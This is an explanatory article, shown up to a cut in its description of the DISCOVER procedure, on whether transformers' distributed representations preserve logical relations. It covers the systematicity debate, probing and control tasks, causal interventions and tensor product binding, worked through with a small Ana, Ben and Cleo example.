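# How transformers store structured knowledge in distributed representations, and whether logical relations survive

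## What does it mean for a network to hold structured knowledge in distributed form?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It learns by predicting text, and much of that text states relations, such as that one person is another's parent, that a whale is a mammal, or that one battle came before another. These statements have logical structure, in that some follow from others and some rule others out. A transformer stores what it has learned as patterns over a very large number of numerical values, not as entries in a table. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were debating whether such patterns can carry logical structure decades before transformers existed.

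The numbers in a transformer are either weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next, or hidden states, which the model computes afresh for each text.

### From tokens to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden states through attention and then a feed-forward step.

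Attention moves information between tokens. Write xᵢ for the hidden state of token i, and Q, K, V and O for four matrices of weights. The layer scores how relevant each earlier token j is to token i, and it turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Here d is the length of the vectors Q xᵢ and K xⱼ, and m runs over all tokens up to and including i. The layer then adds a mixture of the other tokens' contents to xᵢ, in proportion to those shares:

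xᵢ ← xᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

A layer usually runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix A, applies a simple function f (such as one that sets negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix B, and adds the result to the original hidden state: xᵢ ← xᵢ + B f(A xᵢ). Real models also rescale the vectors between steps, and many use variants of these formulas. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context.

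Suppose a prompt reads "Ana is a parent of Ben. Ben's parent is". At the last token, the model can attend strongly to the tokens of the first sentence and retrieve information about Ana from them. The model's weights don't need to store anything about Ana. This is in-context knowledge, which comes from the prompt and is held in the model's hidden states.

Now suppose that the sentence about Ana and Ben appeared only in the training text, and that the prompt reads "Ben's parent is". Attention has no earlier sentence to draw on, so the answer has to come from knowledge stored in the weights, called parametric knowledge. The model can attend to every token of a sentence in the prompt, but a sentence in the training text leaves behind only a small change in the weights. Hidden states mix information from both sources, because the weights add stored information to them as the model processes the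 prompt. Finding a fact in a hidden state therefore doesn't show whether it came from the prompt or the weights.

### Local and distributed encoding

Three units are enough to encode three people in either of two ways.

| Item | Local encoding | Distributed encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Cleo | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

In the local encoding, each unit stands for one person. The cognitive scientist Elman described networks like this, in which each node has a fixed interpretation, such as a grammatical role or the relation "daughter-of". In the distributed encoding, each person is a pattern over several units, and each unit is part of several people's patterns. The middle unit is active for both Ana and Ben, so its activity alone can't distinguish between them.

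The full pattern still identifies the person to anyone who knows the right sums, even though no single unit does. Adding the values of the first two units, subtracting the third, and halving the result gives 1 for Ana and 0 for the other two. Similar sums identify Ben and Cleo.

Distributed encodings save space. Three on-off units can represent three items if each unit stands for one item (a local code), but eight if each item is a pattern across all three units. Vectors with thousands of real-valued entries can hold far more items than they have entries, though with some interference between items. Similar items can also have similar patterns, so training on one item also affects how the network represents similar ones.

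Relations are harder to encode. Adding the patterns for Ana and Ben gives (1, 2, 1), and the sums just described correctly show that Ana and Ben are present and Cleo is absent. But "Ana is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Ana" produce the same total, so the encoding doesn't record who is the parent. Recording which item fills which position is called binding. The classic method is to use tensor product representations, which multiply each item's vector by a vector for its position.

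### Ana, Ben and Cleo

The running example has two atomic facts, meaning facts the text states outright. Each is a triple of subject, relation and object: (Ana, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, parent of, Cleo). Three more facts follow from these two.

| Inferred fact | Rule that licenses it |
|---|---|
| Ben is a child of Ana | If X is a parent of Y, then Y is a child of X |
| Ana is a grandparent of Cleo | If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z |
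| Cleo is not a parent of Ana | Nobody is their own ancestor |

The last one takes an extra step. Parents are ancestors, and an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor too, so Ana is an ancestor of Cleo. If Cleo were a parent of Ana, Ana would be her own ancestor, which is impossible.

A body of knowledge has deductive closure if it contains everything that follows from it. The two atomic facts by themselves do not have it, and no person's beliefs do either. Even this small case is demanding for a network because none of the three inferred facts follows from the two sentences alone. Each also depends on a rule about what "parent" means. Ordinary text seldom states such rules, so a network has to learn them from examples, along with the facts.

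### The comparison with a compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine instructions. The instructions look nothing like the source code, yet they do what it specifies. We can think of a transformer in the same way, with statements as the source code and weights and hidden states as the machine instructions. The question is which logical properties survive the translation. Nobody expects to find the word "parent" in machine code, so the absence of visible symbols in a network's weights is no evidence that the structure is gone.

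The comparison with a compiler fails in an important way, however, because training doesn't guarantee that particular properties are kept. A compiler's author decides which properties the translation must keep and can test or even prove that it keeps them. Training rewards correct predictions on the text at hand, so weights that predict "Ben" after "Ana is a parent of" get full credit for that prediction whether or not they would also predict "Ana" after "Ben is a child of".

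A programmer who wanted a machine to answer questions about grandparents would write into the source code the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, whereas a transformer's training text mostly contains individual cases. When a fact changes, the programmer edits one line and recompiles. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often edit the weights directly, which is closer to patching machine code by hand. Because many facts share the same weights, the edit can also change facts the researchers meant to leave alone.

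### Three senses of survival

"The structure survives" can mean at least three things.

Holding structured knowledge in distributed form can mean that the structure is recoverable. For example, some procedure applied to the weights or hidden states returns the fact that Ana is Ben's parent, with the two people in the right roles. The information is then present in the network, but the model may or may not use it.

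It can mean that the model draws the inferences, for example by answering "Ana" when asked who Cleo's grandparent is. A correct answer is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the model may have memorised the sentence "Ana is a grandparent of Cleo" from its training text without combining any facts. Conversely, an observer might recover both parent facts from a model that never combines them.

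Or it can mean that a change to one fact carries over to the facts that follow from it. Suppose an editor alters the model so that Ben is a parent of Dara and no longer of Cleo. Ana should then be a grandparent of Dara, and Cleo should no longer be a child of Ben. A model that had memorised the grandparent fact as a separate item would still name Ana as Cleo's grandparent, even though it had answered every question correctly before the edit. This is the most demanding of the three senses, because it requires the inferred facts to depend on the atomic ones inside the model.

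### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

The best-known reason to doubt that networks preserve structure comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The paper criticizes connectionism, a theory of human thought that models the mind as a network of simple connected units. Its argument also applies to transformers because it concerns what networks of this type can represent.

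They contrasted connectionism with a view they called Classical. In a Classical system, the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged, and the system's processes respond to that arrangement. For example, a Classical machine might have a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The rule works on both A&B and (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) because it depends only on the form. The connectionist counterpart is a node labelled "A&B" with a connection that excites a node labelled "A". Unlike its label, the "A&B" node has no parts, and the network would run in exactly the same way without the labels.

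The argument then goes as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, that each part means the same in both, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
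4. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. The only basic relation between nodes is that one causes activity in another.
5. So connectionism cannot explain systematicity, and the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents the world.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The memoriser can learn any page without the others, and so can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. An older argument assumed that people can understand infinitely many sentences, which a critic could deny, but the argument from systematicity doesn't need that assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals, though they admit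 that this is an empirical matter. They are betting that no creature can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle and yet be unable to learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

They make the same point about inference. A mind that infers P from P&Q&R should also infer P from P&Q. Nobody infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" but not from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network can be wired to make both inferences or only one, and nothing in the architecture favours having both. In the running example, a network could contain the step from "Ana is a parent of Ben" to "Ben is a child of Ana" but lack the matching step for Ben and Cleo.

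Some connectionists resisted the requirement that parts keep their meaning. Paul Smolensky, the cognitive scientist who devised tensor product representations, held that the representation of "coffee" differs between "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance between the versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an example: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" is the same relation throughout. Similar relations would be enough only if someone could specify a similarity that guarantees the conclusion. Both relations being transitive is not enough, since "furrier than" is transitive too, but turtles being slower than rabbits and rabbits being furrier than Ferraris does not imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris. The reply is strong for exact logical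 relations, but it is less clearly a problem for a system whose word meanings shift a little with context while its relations stay steady enough for the inference at hand.

The premise that network representations lack parts bears most directly on distributed encoding. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a representation has constituents only if its parts are themselves representations that combine to make it up, as the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". By their definition, a pattern spread over a thousand units can still be a single unstructured symbol, even though it obviously has parts in some sense.

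They also consider units that stand for features that include a role, such as "John-as-lover" and "Mary-as-loved". This works for one sentence but fails when two are combined, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" may activate the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Nothing links Mary to the loving rather than the hating. Finer features such as "agent-of-loving-Mary" would fix this, but a network would then need about as many features as a language has sentences. They cite George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

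A connectionist could still choose to build only networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this stipulates systematicity without naming a mechanism that enforces it. The same demand applies to transformers. A model that handles both orders may do so because its training text contained many examples of both. Whether training on text can produce systematic behaviour beyond such cases is an empirical question.

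They do allow that a network can implement a Classical system, since a network can in principle implement any computer. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which disputes their argument, sets out the resulting dilemma. Either connectionist models merely associate unstructured representations, and so can explain very little of cognition, or they process complex representations, and so describe only how the brain implements a Classical mind. Both outcomes are unwelcome for a theory of the human mind, but the second would be good news for someone studying a transformer, because a network that implemented a symbol system would preserve structure very well.

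### Van Gelder's two kinds of compositionality

Several replies challenged the premise that networks have no structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous connectionist attempts to build such representations and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The philosopher Tim van Gelder considered whether such representations are structured in the sense that the argument requires. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), he argued that a representation can have constituents in two different ways.

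On his account, any compositional scheme has a stock of basic types, a usually unlimited set of complex types, and a relation that fixes which types are constituents of which. These do not determine the physical form of a particular complex expression. In a concatenative scheme, every expression literally contains an instance of each of its constituents, as the string "(P&Q)" in written logic contains a "P". A merely functional scheme doesn't require this, but it must have general, effective and reliable processes for building an expression from its constituents and taking it apart again.

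His example is Gödel numbering, a method from mathematical logic that turns each formula into a single number. Suppose the sign for "not" is numbered 3 and P is numbered 5. The formula "not P" then becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears as a digit in 1944, but anyone can recover both, in order, by factoring it into 2s and 3s. The exponent of 2 gives the first symbol and the exponent of 3 gives the second.

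The three-unit code for Ana, Ben and Cleo illustrates the functional standard. The sum (1, 2, 1) contains no visible copy of Ana's pattern (1, 1, 0), which the standard allows. The sum meets the standard for encoding who is present, but not for encoding who is whose parent, because "Ana is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ana's parent" produce the same sum, and no process could recover from it which statement was encoded. This failure is not caused by the representation being distributed.

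Van Gelder thought connectionists already had working examples, including a network by Jordan Pollack that compressed sequences of varying length into a pattern over its hidden units and recovered the elements in order quite reliably. Close analysis found nothing in the patterns that could count as an instance of any element. As van Gelder put it, "representations of structure need not be structured representations". Such patterns still have an internal structure of their own, and those built in grammatically similar ways tend to lie close together in the space of possible patterns. They can therefore resemble one another in ways that reflect their constituents, which is the resource Fodor and Pylyshyn had said networks lacked.

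A Classicist might answer that functional compositionality is just Classical structure implemented on unfamiliar hardware. Van Gelder replies that this answer abandons the Classical position, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper supports him. They insist that the structure of an expression must correspond to a structure of physical states. They describe a mapping F from expressions to brain states in which F(P&Q) always stands in the same physical relation to F(P) and F(Q), and require that the physical counterparts of the symbols cause the system's behaviour. In a functional scheme, the constituents may not be physically present until another process extracts them.

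Van Gelder's case has the same weakness. Being able to take a representation apart shows that its structure is recoverable, but systematic thought needs processes that act on that structure, and he grants that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to build them. He thinks his opponents' best argument is that such processes may prove infeasible for anything as complex as human cognition. He concludes only that nothing rules them out in principle.

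Five years later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed a series of networks proposed as answers to the challenge and found it generally unclear whether they answered it. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that feedforward and recurrent networks, as researchers were then using them, could not demonstrate systematicity in a strong sense, and that van Gelder's distinction between concatenative and functional schemes was not the critical issue. His result does not apply directly to transformers, which belong to neither family of networks from that period. Researchers still use van Gelder's distinction, and they still question what good performance proves. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built a network that handled new combinations almost perfectly on one task without having learned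 reusable parts.

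## How can one test whether a logical relation has been preserved?

A logical relation allows some facts to be turned into others. Because "parent of" has an inverse, (Ana, parent of, Ben) yields (Ben, child of, Ana). An encoding preserves the relation if some operation on the vectors does the same job. Write E(f) for the vector that encodes a fact f, and Φ for an operation on vectors. For inversion, the requirement is

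E(inverse of f) = Φ(E(f))

Inverting the fact and then encoding it gives the same vector as encoding the fact and then applying Φ. Chaining two facts needs an operation Ψ that takes two vectors:

E(chain of f and g) = Ψ(E(f), E(g))

Mathematicians say the two routes commute, and call a map with this property a homomorphism. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019) defines compositional representations this way. The requirement means little unless the operation is also simple and works on facts it was not fitted to.

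### The criterion applied to Ana, Ben and Cleo

The three-number patterns for Ana (1, 1, 0), Ben (0, 1, 1) and Cleo (1, 0, 1) can be used to encode whole facts. Suppose the code for a fact lists the subject's pattern, a number for the relation and the object's pattern, in that order. The number is 1 for "parent of", −1 for "child of" and 2 for "grandparent of".

| Fact | Code |
|---|---|
| Ana is a parent of Ben | (1, 1, 0; 1; 0, 1, 1) |
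| Ben is a child of Ana | (0, 1, 1; −1; 1, 1, 0) |
| Ben is a parent of Cleo | (0, 1, 1; 1; 1, 0, 1) |
| Cleo is a child of Ben | (1, 0, 1; −1; 0, 1, 1) |
| Ana is a grandparent of Cleo | (1, 1, 0; 2; 1, 0, 1) |

Inversion swaps the two patterns and reverses the sign of the middle number. Someone who worked out this rule from Ana and Ben alone could apply it to Ben and Cleo and get the right code. Chaining the two parent facts takes the subject of one and the object of the other and adds the middle numbers, giving 1 + 1 = 2. Negation would need an extra number, say 1 for an assertion and −1 for a denial, and negating a fact would flip that number's sign.

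The facts about Ana and Ben also fit a useless rule that always outputs the code for "Ben is a child of Ana". Only a test on a held-out fact can show that this rule fails. A lookup table with one entry per fact could also fit any number of facts without capturing the relation, so the operation has to be simple.

A code can meet the criterion even if it has lost information. Adding two people's patterns gives the same result whichever of them is the parent. But if the relation number goes at the end, so that "Ana is a parent of Ben" becomes (1, 2, 1; 1), flipping the sign of that number still inverts every fact correctly. A test therefore also has to check that different facts get different codes.

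Nobody knows E in advance for a real transformer, so researchers choose a layer and a token and treat the hidden state there as the code. They expect an approximate match at best.

### Withheld facts and the chance baseline

The most direct test is to check the model's answers without examining its internals. Researchers train a model on "Ana is a parent of Ben", keep "Ben is a child of Ana" out of the training text, and ask whose child Ben is. To test in-context knowledge, they put the parent fact in the prompt, preferably with invented names so that the model can't answer from facts stored in its weights.

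A high score on facts that were absent from training shows that the model draws the inference somehow, but absence is hard to confirm when the training text is web-sized. The score also does not show that the model uses a single rule, since a model trained on both directions of many facts can answer both ways without a unified representation of them. A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may encode the structure but fail to use it.

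Any score also needs comparing with what guessing would achieve. Suppose the prompt contains the two parent facts and asks whose child Ben is. A model that guesses between the two names not in the question, Ana and Cleo, will be right half the time without using the parent relation at all. If the baseline were set at 33% because three people appear in the prompt, that score of 50% would look like modest success. If the prompt contained only the fact about Ana and Ben, the same strategy would score 100%.

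A sounder baseline is the best score available to a rule that sees only some shortcut cue c, such as a word's position or the names in the prompt:

baseline = Σ_c P(c) × max_y P(y | c)

For each value of the cue, the rule predicts the most common answer y. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a baseline of this type for a task based on the six possible orderings of three objects. If all six answers were equally likely, chance accuracy would be 0.1667, but a rule that uses only position in the sequence reaches 0.1771. The gap is small in this task but can be much larger in others.

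### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. If it can predict the parents of people it wasn't trained on, the information is recoverable from those states. But the probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned to compute the answer rather than read it off. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the hidden states keep all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

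Their remedy is the control task. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word a random label from the same 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

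| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good by real accuracy alone, but the one with 1,000 units could have reached most of its score by memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the equivalent control would assign each person a random "parent" and train the same probe to name it.

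Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't help a probe predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe then gets a worse score if it must be large or train on a lot of data to reach high accuracy.

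A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would correct a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

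### Features that a probe finds and the model may not use

Suppose hidden states carry two features, a and b, each equal to 0 or 1. A linear probe can read "a or b" by checking whether a + b exceeds 0.5, and "a and b" by checking whether it exceeds 1.5. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can pick out "exactly one of a and b", known as XOR, so a linear probe can recover XOR only if the hidden states have a separate direction for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a January 2024 LessWrong post, reports that linear probes did recover XORs of apparently unrelated features, even though these XORs had no apparent use in predicting text.

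Commenters offered two explanations for why a probe can find the XOR of a and b. The model may compute a slightly differently when b is present, which would make the XOR a side effect that a probe can detect. Or it may compute many combinations early on in case a later layer uses one of them, and it may well never use the one the probe found. A successful probe for a logical combination is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons with it.

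This case also shows that a naive baseline can make a model look better than it is. If a and b are independent and each is true half the time, "a or b" agrees with XOR in three of the four cases, so a probe that reads only "or" scores 75%, even though guessing would score 50%. One commenter got over 90% on the separate features and at most 75% on their XOR, which "or" alone could explain. Some other probes scored below 50%, apparently because of how the data was split. For example, if most true statements about India fall in the training set, the test set has mostly false ones, and the probe learns a rule that does worse than guessing on the test set.

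### Fitting the operation itself

An algebraic test applies the commuting criterion directly. Researchers collect the codes of many facts and their inverses, fit Φ on some pairs, and measure the distance between Φ(E(f)) and E(inverse of f) on the others. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) applies a similar test to phrases. It measures the mismatch, called homomorphism error, both for adding a modifier and for joining two expressions in sequence. The DISCOVER method instead fits a tensor product representation to a network's vectors.

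A small error on held-out facts is evidence that the codes are related in a regular way, but it can also arise because the codes are all close together, in which case even an operation that always outputs their average will do well. A stricter test is whether the result lies closer to the code for the correct fact than to the code for any wrong one, including the fact with the two people swapped. Researchers can also check laws that the relation obeys. For example, inverting a fact twice should return the original.

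When the fit is poor, the conclusion depends on which operations the researchers allowed. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) argues that if no operation, linear or not, accurately predicts the code of a phrase from the codes of its parts, then the parts don't determine the whole, and phrases with the same meaning will end up in unrelated places. If a linear operation fails, that supports only the weaker conclusion that the structure isn't linear.

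### Causal interventions

A good algebraic fit doesn't show that the model uses the structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Probes test only the first condition. To test whether the system uses the information, researchers change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

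For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, recording whether to carry a 1, and then adding the tens. To test this hypothesis, researchers run the model on 47 + 36, which needs a carry, and on 21 + 14, which doesn't. They copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run's answer changes from 83 to 73, which is not the answer to either sum. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy.

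If the network matches the algorithm under all the swaps that the researchers allow, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network. This is the commuting criterion again, applied to changes instead of facts:

translate(run the network with change i) = run the algorithm with the translated change i

Editing a fact in the weights and checking its consequences is a related test of parametric knowledge.

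In a distributed representation, the carry is unlikely to be stored in a few dedicated units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. In early work, the map could only be a rotation.

### Why the mapping has to be restricted

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has some hidden state leading to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify which inputs a hidden state came from, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply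 a hidden state that leads to that output, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that cannot do the task, which their proof did not cover. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised algorithm checks the order of the names. They used a flexible non-linear map to align this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

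*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies by separating implementation from explanation. It compares the theorem to the philosophers Putnam and Searle's older arguments that, on loose accounts of computation, almost any physical system would count as running a given program. The paper accepts that the network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that an algorithm explains a network's ability only if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs, which requires a map close to how the network itself works. The experiments support this reply, since the non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

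Researchers usually restrict the test to linear maps because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps may stretch a vector. However, some small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, which a linear test would miss.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd grammar rule in *Parasite Features*, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, g for gender (−1 masculine, 1 feminine) and n for number (−1 singular, 1 plural), and the model ignores g when it chooses a verb. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). A linear map can convert each state to the coordinates p = g and q = n − g, which gives "the man" p = −1 and q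 = 0. Replacing his p with the woman's value of 1 and converting back gives n = q + p = 1, which is plural. The model then produces "are", although gender doesn't affect its choice of verb in normal operation.

They found such spurious features in real models, including one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Swapping the feature's value between inputs changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But when they deleted the two-dimensional space containing the feature, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't using that space. Plotting the space also helps to identify spurious features. In the spurious cases, the direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the one that changes the output, while for ordinary subject-verb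 agreement the two can point the same way.

### New pairings of roles and fillers

Researchers can test whether a model treats roles as separate from their fillers by withholding particular pairings of the two from training, while making sure that each role and each filler still appears. For example, Cleo might appear in training only as a child. A model that treats "parent" as a role anyone can fill should still handle a prompt in which she is a parent. Success shows that the model isn't limited to the pairings it has seen, though it may succeed without representing roles and fillers as reusable parts.

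Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed their study to separate the two. Each image showed one coloured object on a black canvas, and the network had to produce the image that would result from a given action. In one task the object moved six pixels left or up, and in the other it rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations, and the networks trained on four. Of the other four, three differed from the nearest training combination in one feature (distance 1) and one differed in two (distance 2). An output counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

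On the movement task, a transformer got about 40% of the distance-1 images right, and a network designed to pick out objects got 1.3%. Neither got any right at distance 2. The researchers' own network, built to copy whole rows and columns of pixels, scored 100% at both distances. On the rotation task, where copying whole lines is the wrong operation, this network partly solved distance 1 and did not generalise meaningfully beyond that.

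The copying network's last layer records where each output pixel came from, so the researchers could check whether it had learned to move objects. They compared how far each pixel moved with how far it should have moved, and scaled the error so that 0 is perfect and 1 matches a random shuffle. On the movement task, the network moved the object's pixels correctly but also moved the background, with an error of about 0.5 for pixels that should have stayed still. A hand-written program that found the object and moved nothing else scored 0.

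## How can one vector record who did what to whom?

Adding the patterns for Ana and Ben gives the same total whichever of them is the parent. Much research on language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a hidden state as a sum of vectors that each stand for one concept. The simplest form of this hypothesis has the same problem, because it represents both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" as cats + chase + dogs. It also gives "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" the same vector.

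Features that include a role, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-as-lover", would make the sums differ, but 50,000 words in 20 roles would need a million features. Nothing would connect Ana-as-subject with Ana-as-object either, so a network would have to learn each one from scratch.

### Binding by multiplication

The alternative is to build the vector for each pairing out of one vector for the item and one for the position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out this method partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He called the item a filler and its position a role. To bind them, multiply every number in the filler vector f by every number in the role vector r. The result is a grid called the outer product, written f ⊗ r, whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. The code for a whole structure is the sum of its grids:

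S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

This is a tensor product representation. An example with two numbers per vector is small enough to work by hand. Let Ana be (2, 1) and Ben (1, 3), and let the role vectors be (1, 0) for subject and (1, 1) for object. The example leaves out the relation itself for now.

| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ana ⊗ subject | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ben ⊗ object | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
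| Sum: Ana is subject, Ben is object | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Sum: Ben is subject, Ana is object | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

The two sums differ, so the code records who is in which role. To get a filler back, multiply the grid by an unbinding vector u:

S u = f₁ (r₁ · u) + f₂ (r₂ · u) + …

If u has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, multiplying by u leaves only the subject's filler. Here u = (1, −1) meets both conditions, and the result is (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is Ana. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives the object's filler, (1, 3), which is Ben. Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The scheme therefore meets van Gelder's functional standard.

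### Interference between roles

Exact unbinding requires a vector worked out from all the roles together. A simpler method uses the role vector itself, and it goes wrong when roles overlap. Multiplying the first sum by the subject vector (1, 0) gives (3, 4), which is Ana plus Ben in equal parts. In general, role j intrudes on role i with a relative weight of

(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

The weight is 1/1 = 1 for the object's intrusion on the subject and 1/2 for the subject's intrusion on the object. It is zero only if the two role vectors are at right angles.

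Exact unbinding also becomes more sensitive to errors as the roles become more similar. If the object role were (1, 0.1), the vector that recovers the subject would be (1, −10), and an error of 0.1 in the second column would shift the answer by 1. If the two role vectors were identical, the grid would hold only the sum of Ana and Ben. Two-number role vectors allow at most two independent roles, so adding the relation as a third filler requires longer role vectors.

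Even perfect unbinding cannot separate facts that share the same roles. Suppose one grid holds both "Ana is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Cleo". The grid then has Ana and Ben as subjects and Ben and Cleo as objects, which also fits "Ana is a parent of Cleo" and "Ben is a parent of Ben". Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem about two sentences held at once. Using more specific roles, such as "subject of the first sentence", avoids the problem, as does a further multiplication that binds each whole fact to its own role.

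For a single fact, the scheme passes the test of a preserved relation. A fixed linear operation that swaps the two role vectors turns the first sum in the table into the second. If the vector also includes the relation, inverting the fact also requires replacing "parent of" with "child of". The same operation works for every pair of people.

### The DISCOVER procedure

Smolensky designed these codes by hand, and in 1990 he thought that learning algorithms were too weak to find representations of sentences by themselves. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, tested whether trained networks had come to use such codes anyway. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the equation

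E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W is a matrix that reshapes the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every item in an input.
2. They run the network on many inputs and record its vectors.
3. They fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output comes as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
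4. They put the equation's output in place of the network's own vectors and count how often the rest of the network still produces the entire correct answer.

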